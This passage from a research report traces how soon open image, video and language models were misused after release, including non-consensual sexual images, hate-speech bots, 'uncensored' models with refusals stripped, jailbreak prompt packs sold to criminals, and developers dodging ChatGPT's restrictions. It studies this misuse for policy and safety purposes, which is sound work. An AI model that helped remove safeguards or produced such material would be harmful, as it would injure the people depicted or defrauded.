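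The table shows that this activity was concentrated in a few models. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the NSFW results on Reddit, and Wan and HunyuanVideo accounted for 78% of the NSFW models on Civitai and the archive. Wan reached this position within about nine months of its release.

The researchers also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, a closed video generator that xAI deliberately allows to produce sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the NSFW results, but its ratio was only 0.58. They collected these figures in November 2025, just before Grok's image editor became a major source of sexualized pictures of real people, so the low ratio was a poor predictor of how people would use Grok next.

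### What a search result can show

A search result is any page that matches a word, so it may be a popular model, a model that nobody downloaded, or a Reddit post complaining that a model is useless. Older models have also had more time to collect matches. The shares cover only the ten families. They exclude videos that people make by animating pictures from an image model, and Kamachee and colleagues say these are a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

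Some search terms were also ambiguous. "Mochi" is a Japanese rice cake and a common name for pets and cartoon characters, "cosmos" can mean a flower or the universe, and "Wan" could match "Obi-Wan" from *Star Wars*. Mochi 1's 13.6% share of ordinary results on Civitai and the archive may therefore include models unrelated to video. Its share on Reddit's general forums was only 4.4%.

Removing Mochi from the comparison raises Wan's share of the ordinary models from 41% to 48% and leaves its share of the NSFW models at about 62%. The ratio of Wan's NSFW share to its ordinary share falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Wan's lead therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful Mochi figure, but the sharp contrast between the two models might.

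In May 2026, the same team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with abusive images and found more than 29,000 models. This later count has a similar weakness, because the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also appear in the names of harmless models. The researchers caution that a name alone is not a clear sign of a model's purpose.

None of these searches measures the number of victims. 404 Media reported that by November 2025 Civitai had also banned models of real people, so results from the site are better evidence about sexual content in general than about likenesses, and nobody can repeat the Flux count there for newer models. Medeiros and colleagues found that people still shared adapters of real people on 4chan, but a forum discussion doesn't provide the complete list of uploads needed to calculate what proportion they make up.

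### Training data, quality or popularity?

Wan accounted for 62% of the NSFW models on Civitai and the archive, and Mochi 1 accounted for 0.7%. Differences in training data are one possible reason, because a model trained on little nudity is worse at producing it. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, people made far less NSFW content with that version.

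The video developers' disclosures, however, point the other way. Of the ten, only Alibaba mentioned filtering NSFW training data in its technical report, in a single sentence without details. Genmo, which makes Mochi 1, mentioned none. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, and they said they had done some filtering. So, according to their makers, both the model with the most sexual use and one with very little had some filtering. How much each company removed may well matter, but nobody outside the companies can check.

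Popularity explains more of Wan's lead. If people who made sexual models had chosen among the ten families as everyone else did, Wan would still have had 41% of the NSFW models, two-thirds of its actual share. Among videos on Civitai, popularity explains nearly all of Wan's lead, since Wan had 91% of the ordinary videos and 94% of the NSFW ones.

Quality probably explains much of that popularity. The Telegram members who discussed Wan on its second day cared about how well it showed movement, which also matters to people making ordinary films. But popularity and sexual use also reinforce each other, because adapters accumulate around popular base models. A comparison made nine months after the release can't separate the two.

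Mochi 1 is harder to explain. If it does account for roughly 13.6% of ordinary models, then many people used it but few used it for sexual content, and low popularity can't explain why so few did. The training data, poor results with human bodies, and the arrival of better models soon afterward could all have contributed. Running the same requests through all ten base models would help distinguish between these explanations.

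### Photo editing in 2026

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) ran a test of that kind for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, using image-editing models on Hugging Face. The site hosts free demos called Spaces, which let anyone run a model in a web browser. On June 25, 2026, the researchers selected the nine models behind the Spaces that the site ranked most relevant for image editing. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short, plain request to undress her.

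Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. The test was small, with one attempt per model, but it needed no tricks or fine-tuning. It took one sentence typed into a free web page, whereas an artist who showed in 2022 that the same thing could be done to a photograph used Stable Diffusion and an editing tool.

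The researchers also used a language model to read the source code of the most-liked Spaces that produce images or video, to see whether their builders had added filters of their own. The sample included nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. Those that did check mostly used the NSFW classifier that came with Stable Diffusion.

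Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. Each Space recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages and used a second AI model to sort them.

About 73% of the requests, or roughly 790, were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted this way were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a child. The remaining requests were for everyday tasks such as restoring an old photograph.

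Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests. That fits the shift from celebrities to private individuals seen on 4chan, though the researchers could not tell how many of the unknown people were real rather than AI-generated.

The researchers consider the 73% a minimum, because Spaces openly labeled as sexual would attract more such requests. But it could overstate the share for image editing in general, because people with an ordinary photograph to fix have many other services, while people whom those services refuse must look elsewhere. Some users may also have reworded a request after seeing an error message, and each new wording would have counted. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so the number of people behind the 1,081 requests is unknown.

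The study was a snapshot, so it can't show how soon after each model's release this use began. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can make such images. Running a similar tool on every new model would at least show exactly when the ability appeared.

### How long the delays were

No dated first case of misuse is known for the newest models, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and H3, but that may be only because nobody watched them as closely as 404 Media watched Wan. Tencent released HunyuanVideo-1.5 in November 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo*. MiniMax, another Chinese company, has published the weights of H3 under a license with unusual restrictions, and *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open* credits H3 with setting a new standard in video generation and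 editing. Open Measures recorded a surge of interest in AI image tools on 4chan in August 2026, but it searched for 41 terms at once, so the surge can't be tied to one release.

Blank cells in the table mark dates that nobody has established.

| Model | Release | Earliest dated misuse | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 22, 2022 | Celebrity deepfakes from a leaked copy, reportedly on August 17; Reddit's bans on August 24 | None, or 2 days at most |
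| SDXL | July 2023 | | |
| Flux | August 2024 | A jump in "Celebrity" models on Civitai in the same month | Probably under a month |
| HunyuanVideo | December 3, 2024 | Popular by late February 2025 in a Telegram channel for NCII | 12 weeks at most |
| Wan 2.1 | February 2025 | Pornographic videos and sexual variants on Civitai | About 1 day |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | November 2025 | | |

The table doesn't show that people now start misusing new models sooner. Misuse of Stable Diffusion reportedly began before its official release, so there was no delay for later models to shorten. The 12 weeks for HunyuanVideo is an upper limit based on the date of a news report, and the abuse may have begun in the first days. Wan's figure of one day is the most precise but is unlikely to be typical, because a model is more likely to make the news if people adopt it for pornography overnight than if they ignore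 it.

Shared tools do seem to have appeared faster for later models. The earliest sexual model researchers have found for Stable Diffusion dates from October 2022, about two months after the release. For Wan, a purpose-built sexual variant was available within about a day. By 2025 hobbyists already had the training software and a hub, which they had to wait for in 2022. Some earlier tools may have disappeared before anyone counted them, so the true difference could be smaller.

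These dates also cover only sexual content and likenesses, because that is what the journalists and researchers who studied Flux, HunyuanVideo and Wan were looking for. Nobody has dated the first faked disaster or copied artist for the same models. Sexual use came quickly after at least one later release and probably after others, but whether it again came before the other harms is untested.

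## Do open language and voice models show the same order?

Image and video models can show a recognizable person doing something that never happened. Language models produce text, such as stories, insults, emails and computer code, so we can use them to check whether harms appear in the same order when nobody's face is involved. The earliest well-documented misuse of an open language model was hate speech, more than two months before Stable Diffusion's release.

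### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made a model he called GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. GPT-J is an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Gorwa and Veale report that the training data contained more than 130 million posts, while Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports 3.3 million threads.

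*Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes how Kilcher used the model to run a few bot accounts on the same board. After a few days, users worked out that some posters were bots. Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back, and they posted about 30,000 messages in total. He revealed the stunt in a video on June 3, 2022, so the posts must have begun some days earlier.

Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the company stepped in, according to Fortune (2022). The company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo, but the staff eventually blocked access completely.

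One student tried the demo four times with harmless text and got a racial slur on one attempt and an antisemitic conspiracy theory on another. Kilcher replied to his critics that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm, or even a likely one that the unmodified GPT-J could not have caused. Other researchers answered that harm was very likely and that it was unethical to use bots on people who had not agreed to it, according to The Gradient. The board was already full of such posts, so the bots probably added little harm there, but anyone who had downloaded the model could have used it elsewhere.

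GPT-4chan was both the first recorded instance of hate speech from an open language model and the first shared tool for producing it, and it appeared very early. But it was one researcher's stunt, so it doesn't show that a community had taken up the practice.

### The LLaMA leak

Much more activity followed the release of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in late February 2023. A week later, on March 3, a downloadable copy appeared on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, summarizes a later letter in which two US senators complained to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked from a similar research release seven months earlier.

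Developers usually train chatbots to refuse some requests. An uncensored model is an open-weight language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful ones. FreedomGPT, an early chatbot advertised as having no restrictions, had been public for less than a week on March 31, according to TechBriefly (2023). It used Alpaca, which Stanford University researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. FreedomGPT was therefore available within four weeks of the LLaMA leak.

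Others soon followed. In early July, the New York Times described a wave of unmoderated chatbots, many made by volunteers for little or no money (quoted in Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots*, 2023). One developer said he wanted his model to answer him without arguing. Some people just dislike being refused, and an uncensored model doesn't depict anyone, so it is weaker evidence of harm than a deepfake model.

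### Sexual role-play

By June 2023, people were using LLaMA for sexual role-play, in which a user and a chatbot write a scene together. The AI Incident Database's *Individual developers or creators using Meta's LLaMA model* dates its entry to June 26 and cites a Washington Post report on a chatbot that allegedly took part in scenes of rape and abuse. June 26 is 16 weeks after the leak, but it is the date of a news report, so the practice probably began sooner.

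Sexual role-play began with closed models. Users had been flirting with Replika, a closed chatbot, since 2016, and others found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions soon after its release in November 2022. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders for the Fortune article *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. One said that small companies had built sexual chatbots on top of ChatGPT and were constantly dodging OpenAI's attempts to stop them. With LLaMA, developers no longer had to evade OpenAI. The founders of eight services said they used or had used Meta's models, and one developer called the improvement over earlier open models "huge".

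One site's history shows how the business changed. The founder started it in March 2023 because Character.AI did not allow certain kinds of chat. At first, the site only let people share written scenarios. In July it added its own paid chat service, built on Meta's newer Llama 2, and by January 2024 the founder put its revenue at more than $1 million a year.

By then the site offered more than 500 scenarios that sexualized children, and Weiss and Sternlicht found that these were its most popular. The chats were text-only and the characters were fictional. Legal scholars told the reporters that it would be hard to hold anyone liable. Meta's terms prohibited such use, but when asked, the company gave no example of punishing anyone for it. Experts disagreed about whether these chats make real abuse more or less likely, and neither side had much evidence.

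### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers were advertising chatbots to criminals by the spring of 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services in a search of nine underground markets and forums. The earliest advertisement it found, from April 12, 2023, was for a set of prompts meant to make an existing chatbot ignore its restrictions. The number of advertisements rose from 2 to 12 during July and August.

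The researchers obtained nine of the services and tried to identify the model behind each by reading its code, monitoring its network traffic or checking the page that hosted it. Six appeared to use OpenAI's closed models, and two consisted of prompts. Only FreedomGPT appeared to use an open model, an uncensored version of Llama 2. The table also includes WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two best-known names, and two later products that reused WormGPT's name.

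| Product | First advertised or released | What it ran on | Open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomGPT | March 2023 | Alpaca, later an uncensored Llama 2 | Yes |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | April 2023 | Prompts for use with a chatbot | No model of their own |
| WormGPT | July 2023 | GPT-J, according to its seller | Unconfirmed |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| XXXGPT, BadGPT | July and August 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No |
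| WolfGPT, Evil-GPT | July and August 2023 | Older OpenAI models | No |
| EscapeGPT | August 2023 | GPT-3.5, according to its network traffic | Probably not |
| DarkGPT | Undated | An older OpenAI model, according to its own chat page | Probably not |
| A later "WormGPT" | October 2024 | Mixtral | Yes |
| Another "WormGPT" | February 2025 | xAI's Grok | No |

WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired its older models in January 2024, which supports several of these identifications. The retirement would not have affected a seller with a copy of an open model.

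WormGPT brought in about $28,000 in less than two months, but the researchers paid and never got access, and other buyers made the same complaint. FraudGPT's sellers didn't deliver either. Some of this trade may have been criminals cheating one another. The security company Cato Networks traced the two later versions of WormGPT to Grok and Mixtral, CyberScoop reports. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* gives their dates.

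*Malla* also examined 198 chatbots that users had posted on two public platforms. On request, these chatbots produced malicious code, scam emails or fake websites. Only one platform gave dates, and its earliest chatbot was from February 27, 2023, four days before the LLaMA leak. The 198 chatbots used five models, only one of which was open. So criminals who wanted a chatbot in 2023 mostly got a disguised version of a commercial one.

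Most criminals seem to have had little use for these products. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analyzed 97,895 cybercrime forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. They found plenty of advertisements and requests for "Dark AI", but very little discussion of whether it worked. They quote one advertisement from the first three months of 2023, earlier than any in *Malla*, but do not identify the model behind it. People who used AI mostly chose ordinary commercial products, and beginners got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. The study covers forums that researchers can read, so organized gangs and governments may behave differently.

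### Counting uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Malla*, was the first large count of uncensored models. It identified 11,598 on Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 700,000 language models in June 2024. The researchers checked only 17,104 candidates, which they found mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". They trained software to classify each candidate based on its description, its training data and the models it came from. For example, a compressed copy of an uncensored model is probably uncensored too. They tested 84 of the models that the software had classified as uncensored, and all 84 were.

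The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The rise began the month after the LLaMA leak, which fits the dates of the early chatbots. But about three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of other models, so the growth partly reflects people repackaging existing models to run on cheaper computers.

The total also includes models that nobody altered. The researchers counted any model without safety training as uncensored, and the most popular one on their list, with 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI. Seven models released by Mistral AI or EleutherAI account for roughly 40% of all downloads in the study, so the total is a poor measure of demand for models that hobbyists have uncensored.

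The earliest date in the study is also misleading. The study dates 36 models to March 2, 2022, the day Hugging Face began recording when models were created. One of them is GPT-J, which *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* (Apostol, 2025) dates to 2021. At least one of the 36 was a modified version of another, so hobbyists may have shared altered models, including sexual ones, before GPT-4chan.

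The models' descriptions and tags show what their makers advertised. The categories overlap, and the researchers assigned them by keyword.

| Advertised use | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual or other NSFW role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| NSFW stories | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Hacking and other offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
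| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sexual uses were far more common than hacking or hate speech. The researchers also found 52 websites that ran on these models. Of these, 37 offered NSFW role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered NSFW stories. Some sites offered more than one of these.

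There is much less evidence of criminal use. Out of 16,106 posts from three underground forums, 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted an app, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for paid products such as WormGPT. The posts show that some people on criminal forums wanted open models and helped one another get them, but not how many used them in a crime or whether anyone lost money.

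### From models to applications

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a later period, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It identifies 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of about 2.4 copies per original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

In late 2025, someone released a tool that made uncensoring much easier. Makers had been publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month, and afterward they published about 338. Interest in open language models was growing in general, though. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading ones and found that their combined downloads rose from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026. Uploads and downloads are different measures, but uncensored models may have grown no faster than the rest of the field.

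10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Only 92 applications, or about 6%, were for NSFW role-play or stories. This mix differs sharply from that of the websites in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, probably because many of those websites came from directories of sexual chatbots, while GitHub is for programmers.

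The number of new applications followed ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. It rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the jump in new models. This faster growth coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that installs and runs a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications included a reference to Ollama, and those for 14% included a reference to downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

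This suggests that how easily people can install a model matters more than how many new models there are. It isn't proof, because AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025 and made all kinds of applications easier to write. Developers may also take months to respond to new models, and the data end soon after the jump.

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This figure warrants more caution than the others because a language model, GPT-5, made the judgments in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand or measured its error rate. Even experts find it hard to tell whether a hacking tool is meant for attackers or for people testing their own systems.

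Two other studies give reasons to doubt the 25% figure. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security specialists read 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models and judged only 14 of them, about 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for NSFW role-play or stories, so even that number depends on treating sexual fiction as malicious. Hughes and colleagues had a smaller language model sort forum discussions about AI coding. About 80% of the discussions it picked out were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. GPT-5 is a stronger model and may have done better, but 25% is still best read as a rough estimate of how many applications a model would classify as malicious.

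### What matches the order for images

| Misuse of language models | Earliest dated evidence | Did it use an open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts by bots | Shortly before June 3, 2022 | Yes |
| Public chatbots that could produce malicious code or scams | February 27, 2023 | Mostly not |
| A general chatbot without restrictions | Late March 2023 | Yes |
| Tools advertised to criminals | By the end of March 2023 | Unknown for the earliest |
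| Sexual role-play | By June 26, 2023 | Yes, though it began on closed models |

Hate speech was the first harm recorded and sexual role-play the last, which differs from the order for images. The order by volume is similar, since sexual uses outnumber every other specific purpose among uncensored models, as they do among the rule-breaking models on image hubs. With both language and image models, a leak gave hobbyists early access to an important model, and a few skilled people supplied many others.

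Hate speech was recorded early but has remained a small category for both language and voice models. The early date comes from one man who announced what he had done, whereas someone who wrote sexual stories with GPT-J at home in 2021 would have had no reason to tell anyone. The first recorded case is therefore a poor guide to what most people did with these models.

Open language and image models differ more in whom they harm than in when the harms appeared. Tens of thousands of image models depict real people, but uncensored language models are mostly used for fiction, general chat and coding, which target nobody in particular. Closed models also played a larger part in the misuse of text than of images. Most of the criminal chatbots that researchers could identify in 2023 ran on closed models, so open weights added less to what was already possible with text than they did for celebrity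 nudes.

Text often needs further steps before it harms anyone. A fake nude can hurt the person it shows as soon as someone shares it, but a scam email has to reach somebody, persuade them and lead to a payment that the criminal can collect. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides fraud into six stages and examines how members of Dread, a dark web forum, discussed them. Most mentions of AI concerned preparation. Only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000 were in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money, and AI did not come up in those two stages until 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. This evidence covers only what people discussed, and it includes closed models as well as open ones.

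A racist message or advice that encourages self-harm can directly hurt whoever reads it. These harms need no payment or further technical work, which may be why GPT-4chan caused trouble within days.

### Voice cloning

It is harder to say where voice models fall in this order. Hughes and colleagues found that voice cloning and text-to-speech were a small but steady topic on cybercrime forums. These discussions grew out of earlier ones that predated ChatGPT, and they didn't surge after any particular release. One might expect early misuse by analogy with deepfake images, since a voice-cloning model imitates a particular person's speech or singing.

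A count of discussions can't show whether people were using open or closed tools, or whether they had impersonated anyone, so it can't establish whether fraud, harassment or the copying of singers' voices came first. Working out the order would take dated cases where both the person imitated and the model used are known.

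## Why do sexual images and copied likenesses come first?

People were using AI to make fake sexual videos of celebrities almost five years before Stable Diffusion came out. In November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, where members put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. The fake nudes of August 2022 continued this practice with a much better tool, which helps explain why they appeared so quickly. But fraud and political deception are far older than AI, so a long history can't be the only reason some harms appear within days of a release and others don't.

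### Face-swapping before 2022

The forum's first software was difficult to use. In January 2018, another Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that made face-swapping far easier, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. The journalist who first investigated the forum recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* that every fan of fake pornography soon seemed to be making videos, with varying success. Reddit closed the forum that February. Many members moved to a website devoted to deepfakes, where they could watch videos and help one another make them, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes.

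In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) estimated that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. They worked for Deeptrace, a company that develops detection software, and found 14,678 deepfake videos on the public web in June and July 2019, almost double the total from the previous December. Every pornographic video they analyzed showed a woman, while men made up 61% of the people in the non-sexual YouTube videos they analyzed.

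Their method skewed the count toward pornography. They found websites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and counted the videos there. On YouTube, they counted only videos from channels that specialized in deepfakes, because searching for "deepfake" returned too many videos about deepfakes. Someone trying to pass off a fake as real would be unlikely to post it on such a channel. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that the team also largely skipped the dark web and rarely looked beyond English-language sites.

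Even so, the imbalance is too large for the method to explain easily. The team found about 14,000 pornographic videos and 600 others. If the true numbers were equal, the team must have missed more than 95% of the non-sexual videos.

The totals were small by later standards. *From Celebrities to Anyone* counted 8,203 sexual videos on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. That was more than half the number Deeptrace had found on the whole public web, although most of the newer videos lasted only five to eight seconds. People already wanted this material in 2017, but they made far more of it once the tools improved.

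### Demand that was already there

Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) point out in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* that sexual material has often been an early use of new technology, including home video and the internet. They interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Some wanted to satisfy a niche interest, and others wanted to learn technical skills, earn money or join a community. A few had started because a safety filter on an ordinary AI tool made them curious.

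Three of the 28 interviewees said they had made NCII. Their reasons included sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment. The researchers recruited from communities whose rules forbade such images, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is. But these motives existed before open image models, and people could act on them as soon as a suitable tool came out.

Demand for fake images of private people is also older than Stable Diffusion. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes abusers who edited photographs by hand in programs such as Photoshop, and a middle-school student who commissioned a sexual deepfake of two girls in 2021. Despite this demand, celebrities were the first recorded victims of Stable Diffusion, partly because the base model could already draw them.

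Many people also wanted to copy characters and faces, mostly for harmless reasons. Fans were drawing other people's characters long before AI, and Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "character" on half of Civitai's models and "anime" on about a third. Hobbyists built tools to put their own families into pictures, and the same tools worked just as well on an actress who had not consented.

Demand can't be the whole explanation, though. In August 2022, plenty of people also wanted to win elections or steal money.

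### Working alone, with rough results

A person with the leaked weights could make a celebrity nude without anyone else's help, which may help explain why sexual images came first. However, the fake flood in Shizuoka also took only one person and a short prompt, yet it did not appear until five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. The poster had to wait for a typhoon, because people would not have believed a picture of a flood in dry weather. GPT-4chan fits the explanation better, since one researcher produced tens of thousands of hateful posts by himself.

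Medeiros and colleagues found that people who make sexual images also rely on forums for tools and advice. One guide shared on 4chan explained how to cut the time to make a video with Wan 2.1 from 50 minutes to 5. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that the guide's author wrote it as a general tutorial, with no particular focus on sexual content.

Someone making sexual images or copying a likeness can use adapters and guides that strangers published months earlier, even if those strangers have since lost interest. A fraudster, however, needs a particular victim to respond, and may also need an accomplice to move the money before the bank notices.

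The rough quality of early deepfakes is a more convincing explanation for the early years. IEEE Spectrum quotes Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, as saying that viewers had to suspend disbelief to accept a face-swapped video, and that viewers of pornography do so readily. DW quotes a Reddit user who defended the 2018 forum by asking, "If they’re clearly fake, what’s the problem?" By contrast, a fake meant to mislead people fails if they notice it is fake. Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfakes of the time could not fool most people.

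The woman in a video can suffer even if everyone knows it is fake. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Ajder and colleagues that such videos are terrifying and demeaning, and can make it hard to stay online or keep a job. Fakes could therefore cause harm before they were realistic enough to deceive people. This mattered in 2017 and probably still mattered in August 2022, but it matters less now that open models can produce pictures that trained analysts mistake for photographs.

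Because the image itself does the harm, cases involving images also start to count earlier than fraud cases. A fake nude counts as abuse once someone makes or shares it, and a model trained on an illustrator's work counts as a copy once someone uploads it. A cloned voice usually counts as fraud only after someone tries to deceive a victim with it, and often only after the victim has paid. If researchers counted every cloned voice made with criminal intent, fraud would appear earlier in the record.

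### Training data and rewards

Kamachee and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including some child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People could therefore use the model to make fake nudes in August 2022 without fine-tuning it. Famous people's likenesses and artists' work were copied first because pictures of both were plentiful.

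Sexual training data in a base model seems to save people time and effort, but earlier and later cases show that it isn't essential for this kind of misuse. The face-swappers of 2017 took their sexual scenes from existing videos. Wan 2.1's developers said they had filtered its training data, but people adapted the model for pornography within about a day.

Hobbyists' fine-tuning then made sexual images even easier to make. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly depicted women nude and often depicted men in professional clothes. Two versions of Stable Diffusion showed the same bias less strongly. The test was small, but it suggests that hobbyists' fine-tuning strengthened a bias already present in the original models.

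The software that hobbyists used for training also favored sexual images. Each training picture needs a caption, and many people generate captions automatically. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning software for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% of the adapters matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many explicit tags and comparatively few for subjects such as nature. People who used these captions got detailed control over sexual features whether or not they wanted it.

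Attention and money are weaker explanations for the first cases. 4chan users were making celebrity nudes three months before Civitai opened, and Ghosh and colleagues found that requesters there later paid barely more for NSFW work than for other work. Rewards may have had more effect on the growth of sexual content. Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai's virtual currency, leaderboard and tags encouraged people to post whatever drew attention, and the share of images that were sexual did rise steeply. They couldn't test this explanation because they had no data from a similar site without such rewards.

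Money mattered more to people who sold the abuse as a service. All nine dedicated deepfake pornography sites that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 carried advertising. The nudification app DeepNude went online on June 23 of that year and charged $50 to remove a large watermark. Four days later, a critical article drew so many visitors that the site crashed within a day. The creators withdrew the app, then sold the business for $30,000. In their sales listing, they claimed 95,464 active users in June, though sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

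### Why deception takes longer

Political deception depended less on AI. In May 2019, someone used ordinary editing software to slow down a video of the Speaker of the US House of Representatives so that she seemed to slur her words. By the end of July, it had more than 6.3 million views on Twitter, helped by a retweet from the president.

People want sexual images that show particular faces in particular scenes, so each new request needs a new image. A single edited video, by contrast, can serve an audience of millions, so the cost of making it hardly matters. Technology that makes images cheaper therefore helps someone who wants a hundred personalized pictures more than someone who wants one convincing political fake.

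A misleading picture also needs people willing to believe it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that people rarely ask to be misinformed, but often want information that is easy to get and useful for their goals. Reducing the supply of false content is therefore only a partial remedy. By the same reasoning, increasing the supply won't necessarily mislead many more people, unless it reaches them and fits what they already want to hear.

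Both political crises that Ajder and colleagues studied involved a video that people called fake, but experts found no sign of manipulation in either one. In Gabon, the government released a video of the president, who had been absent for months, and opponents said it was fake. Soldiers cited his odd appearance in the video when they attempted a coup a week later. In Malaysia, a minister said that a sex tape was a deepfake meant to ruin him. Counts of fake videos miss this kind of harm because suspicion alone can cause it.

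Fraud takes more work than making a sexual image. In March 2019, a caller who sounded like the head of a German company persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to send $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The criminals had to know whom to call, imitate the right person, give a plausible reason for the payment, have an account ready and move the money on. The company's insurer said the caller had used a synthetic voice, but nobody published evidence for this. If the insurer was right, criminals used a synthetic voice for this fraud 16 months after the first face-swapping forum opened.

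Large profits can give the few people able to organize an elaborate scam good reason to keep trying, despite the extra work. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an employee who transferred $25 million after a video call in which scammers used AI to impersonate several of his coworkers.

### A toy calculation

An invented calculation shows how the number of people and the difficulty of the task combine. Suppose that N people each make a attempts a month, and that every attempt has s steps, each with a probability p of success. If the steps are independent, the average wait for the first success, in months, is

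T = 1 / (N × a × pˢ)

Suppose first that making a fake image takes a single step, and that 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of succeeding each day. Together they succeed 100 times a day on average, so the first success comes after about 15 minutes.

Now suppose that 50 people each attempt a fraud once a month. They have to make the fake, choose a victim, reach the victim, persuade them and collect the money. If each of these five steps has a 20% chance of success, an attempt works 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 tries. At 50 tries a month, the average wait for the first success is about five years. If a new tool raises the chance at every step to 60%, that wait falls to about eight days.

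| Invented case | People | Tries per person | Chance that a try succeeds | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake image | 10,000 | 1 a day | 1% | 15 minutes |
| Fraud with five steps at 20% | 50 | 1 a month | 0.03% | 5 years |
| The same fraud with ten times as many people | 500 | 1 a month | 0.03% | 6 months |
| The same fraud with one step raised to 60% | 50 | 1 a month | 0.1% | 21 months |
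| The same fraud with all five steps raised to 60% | 50 | 1 a month | 7.8% | 8 days |

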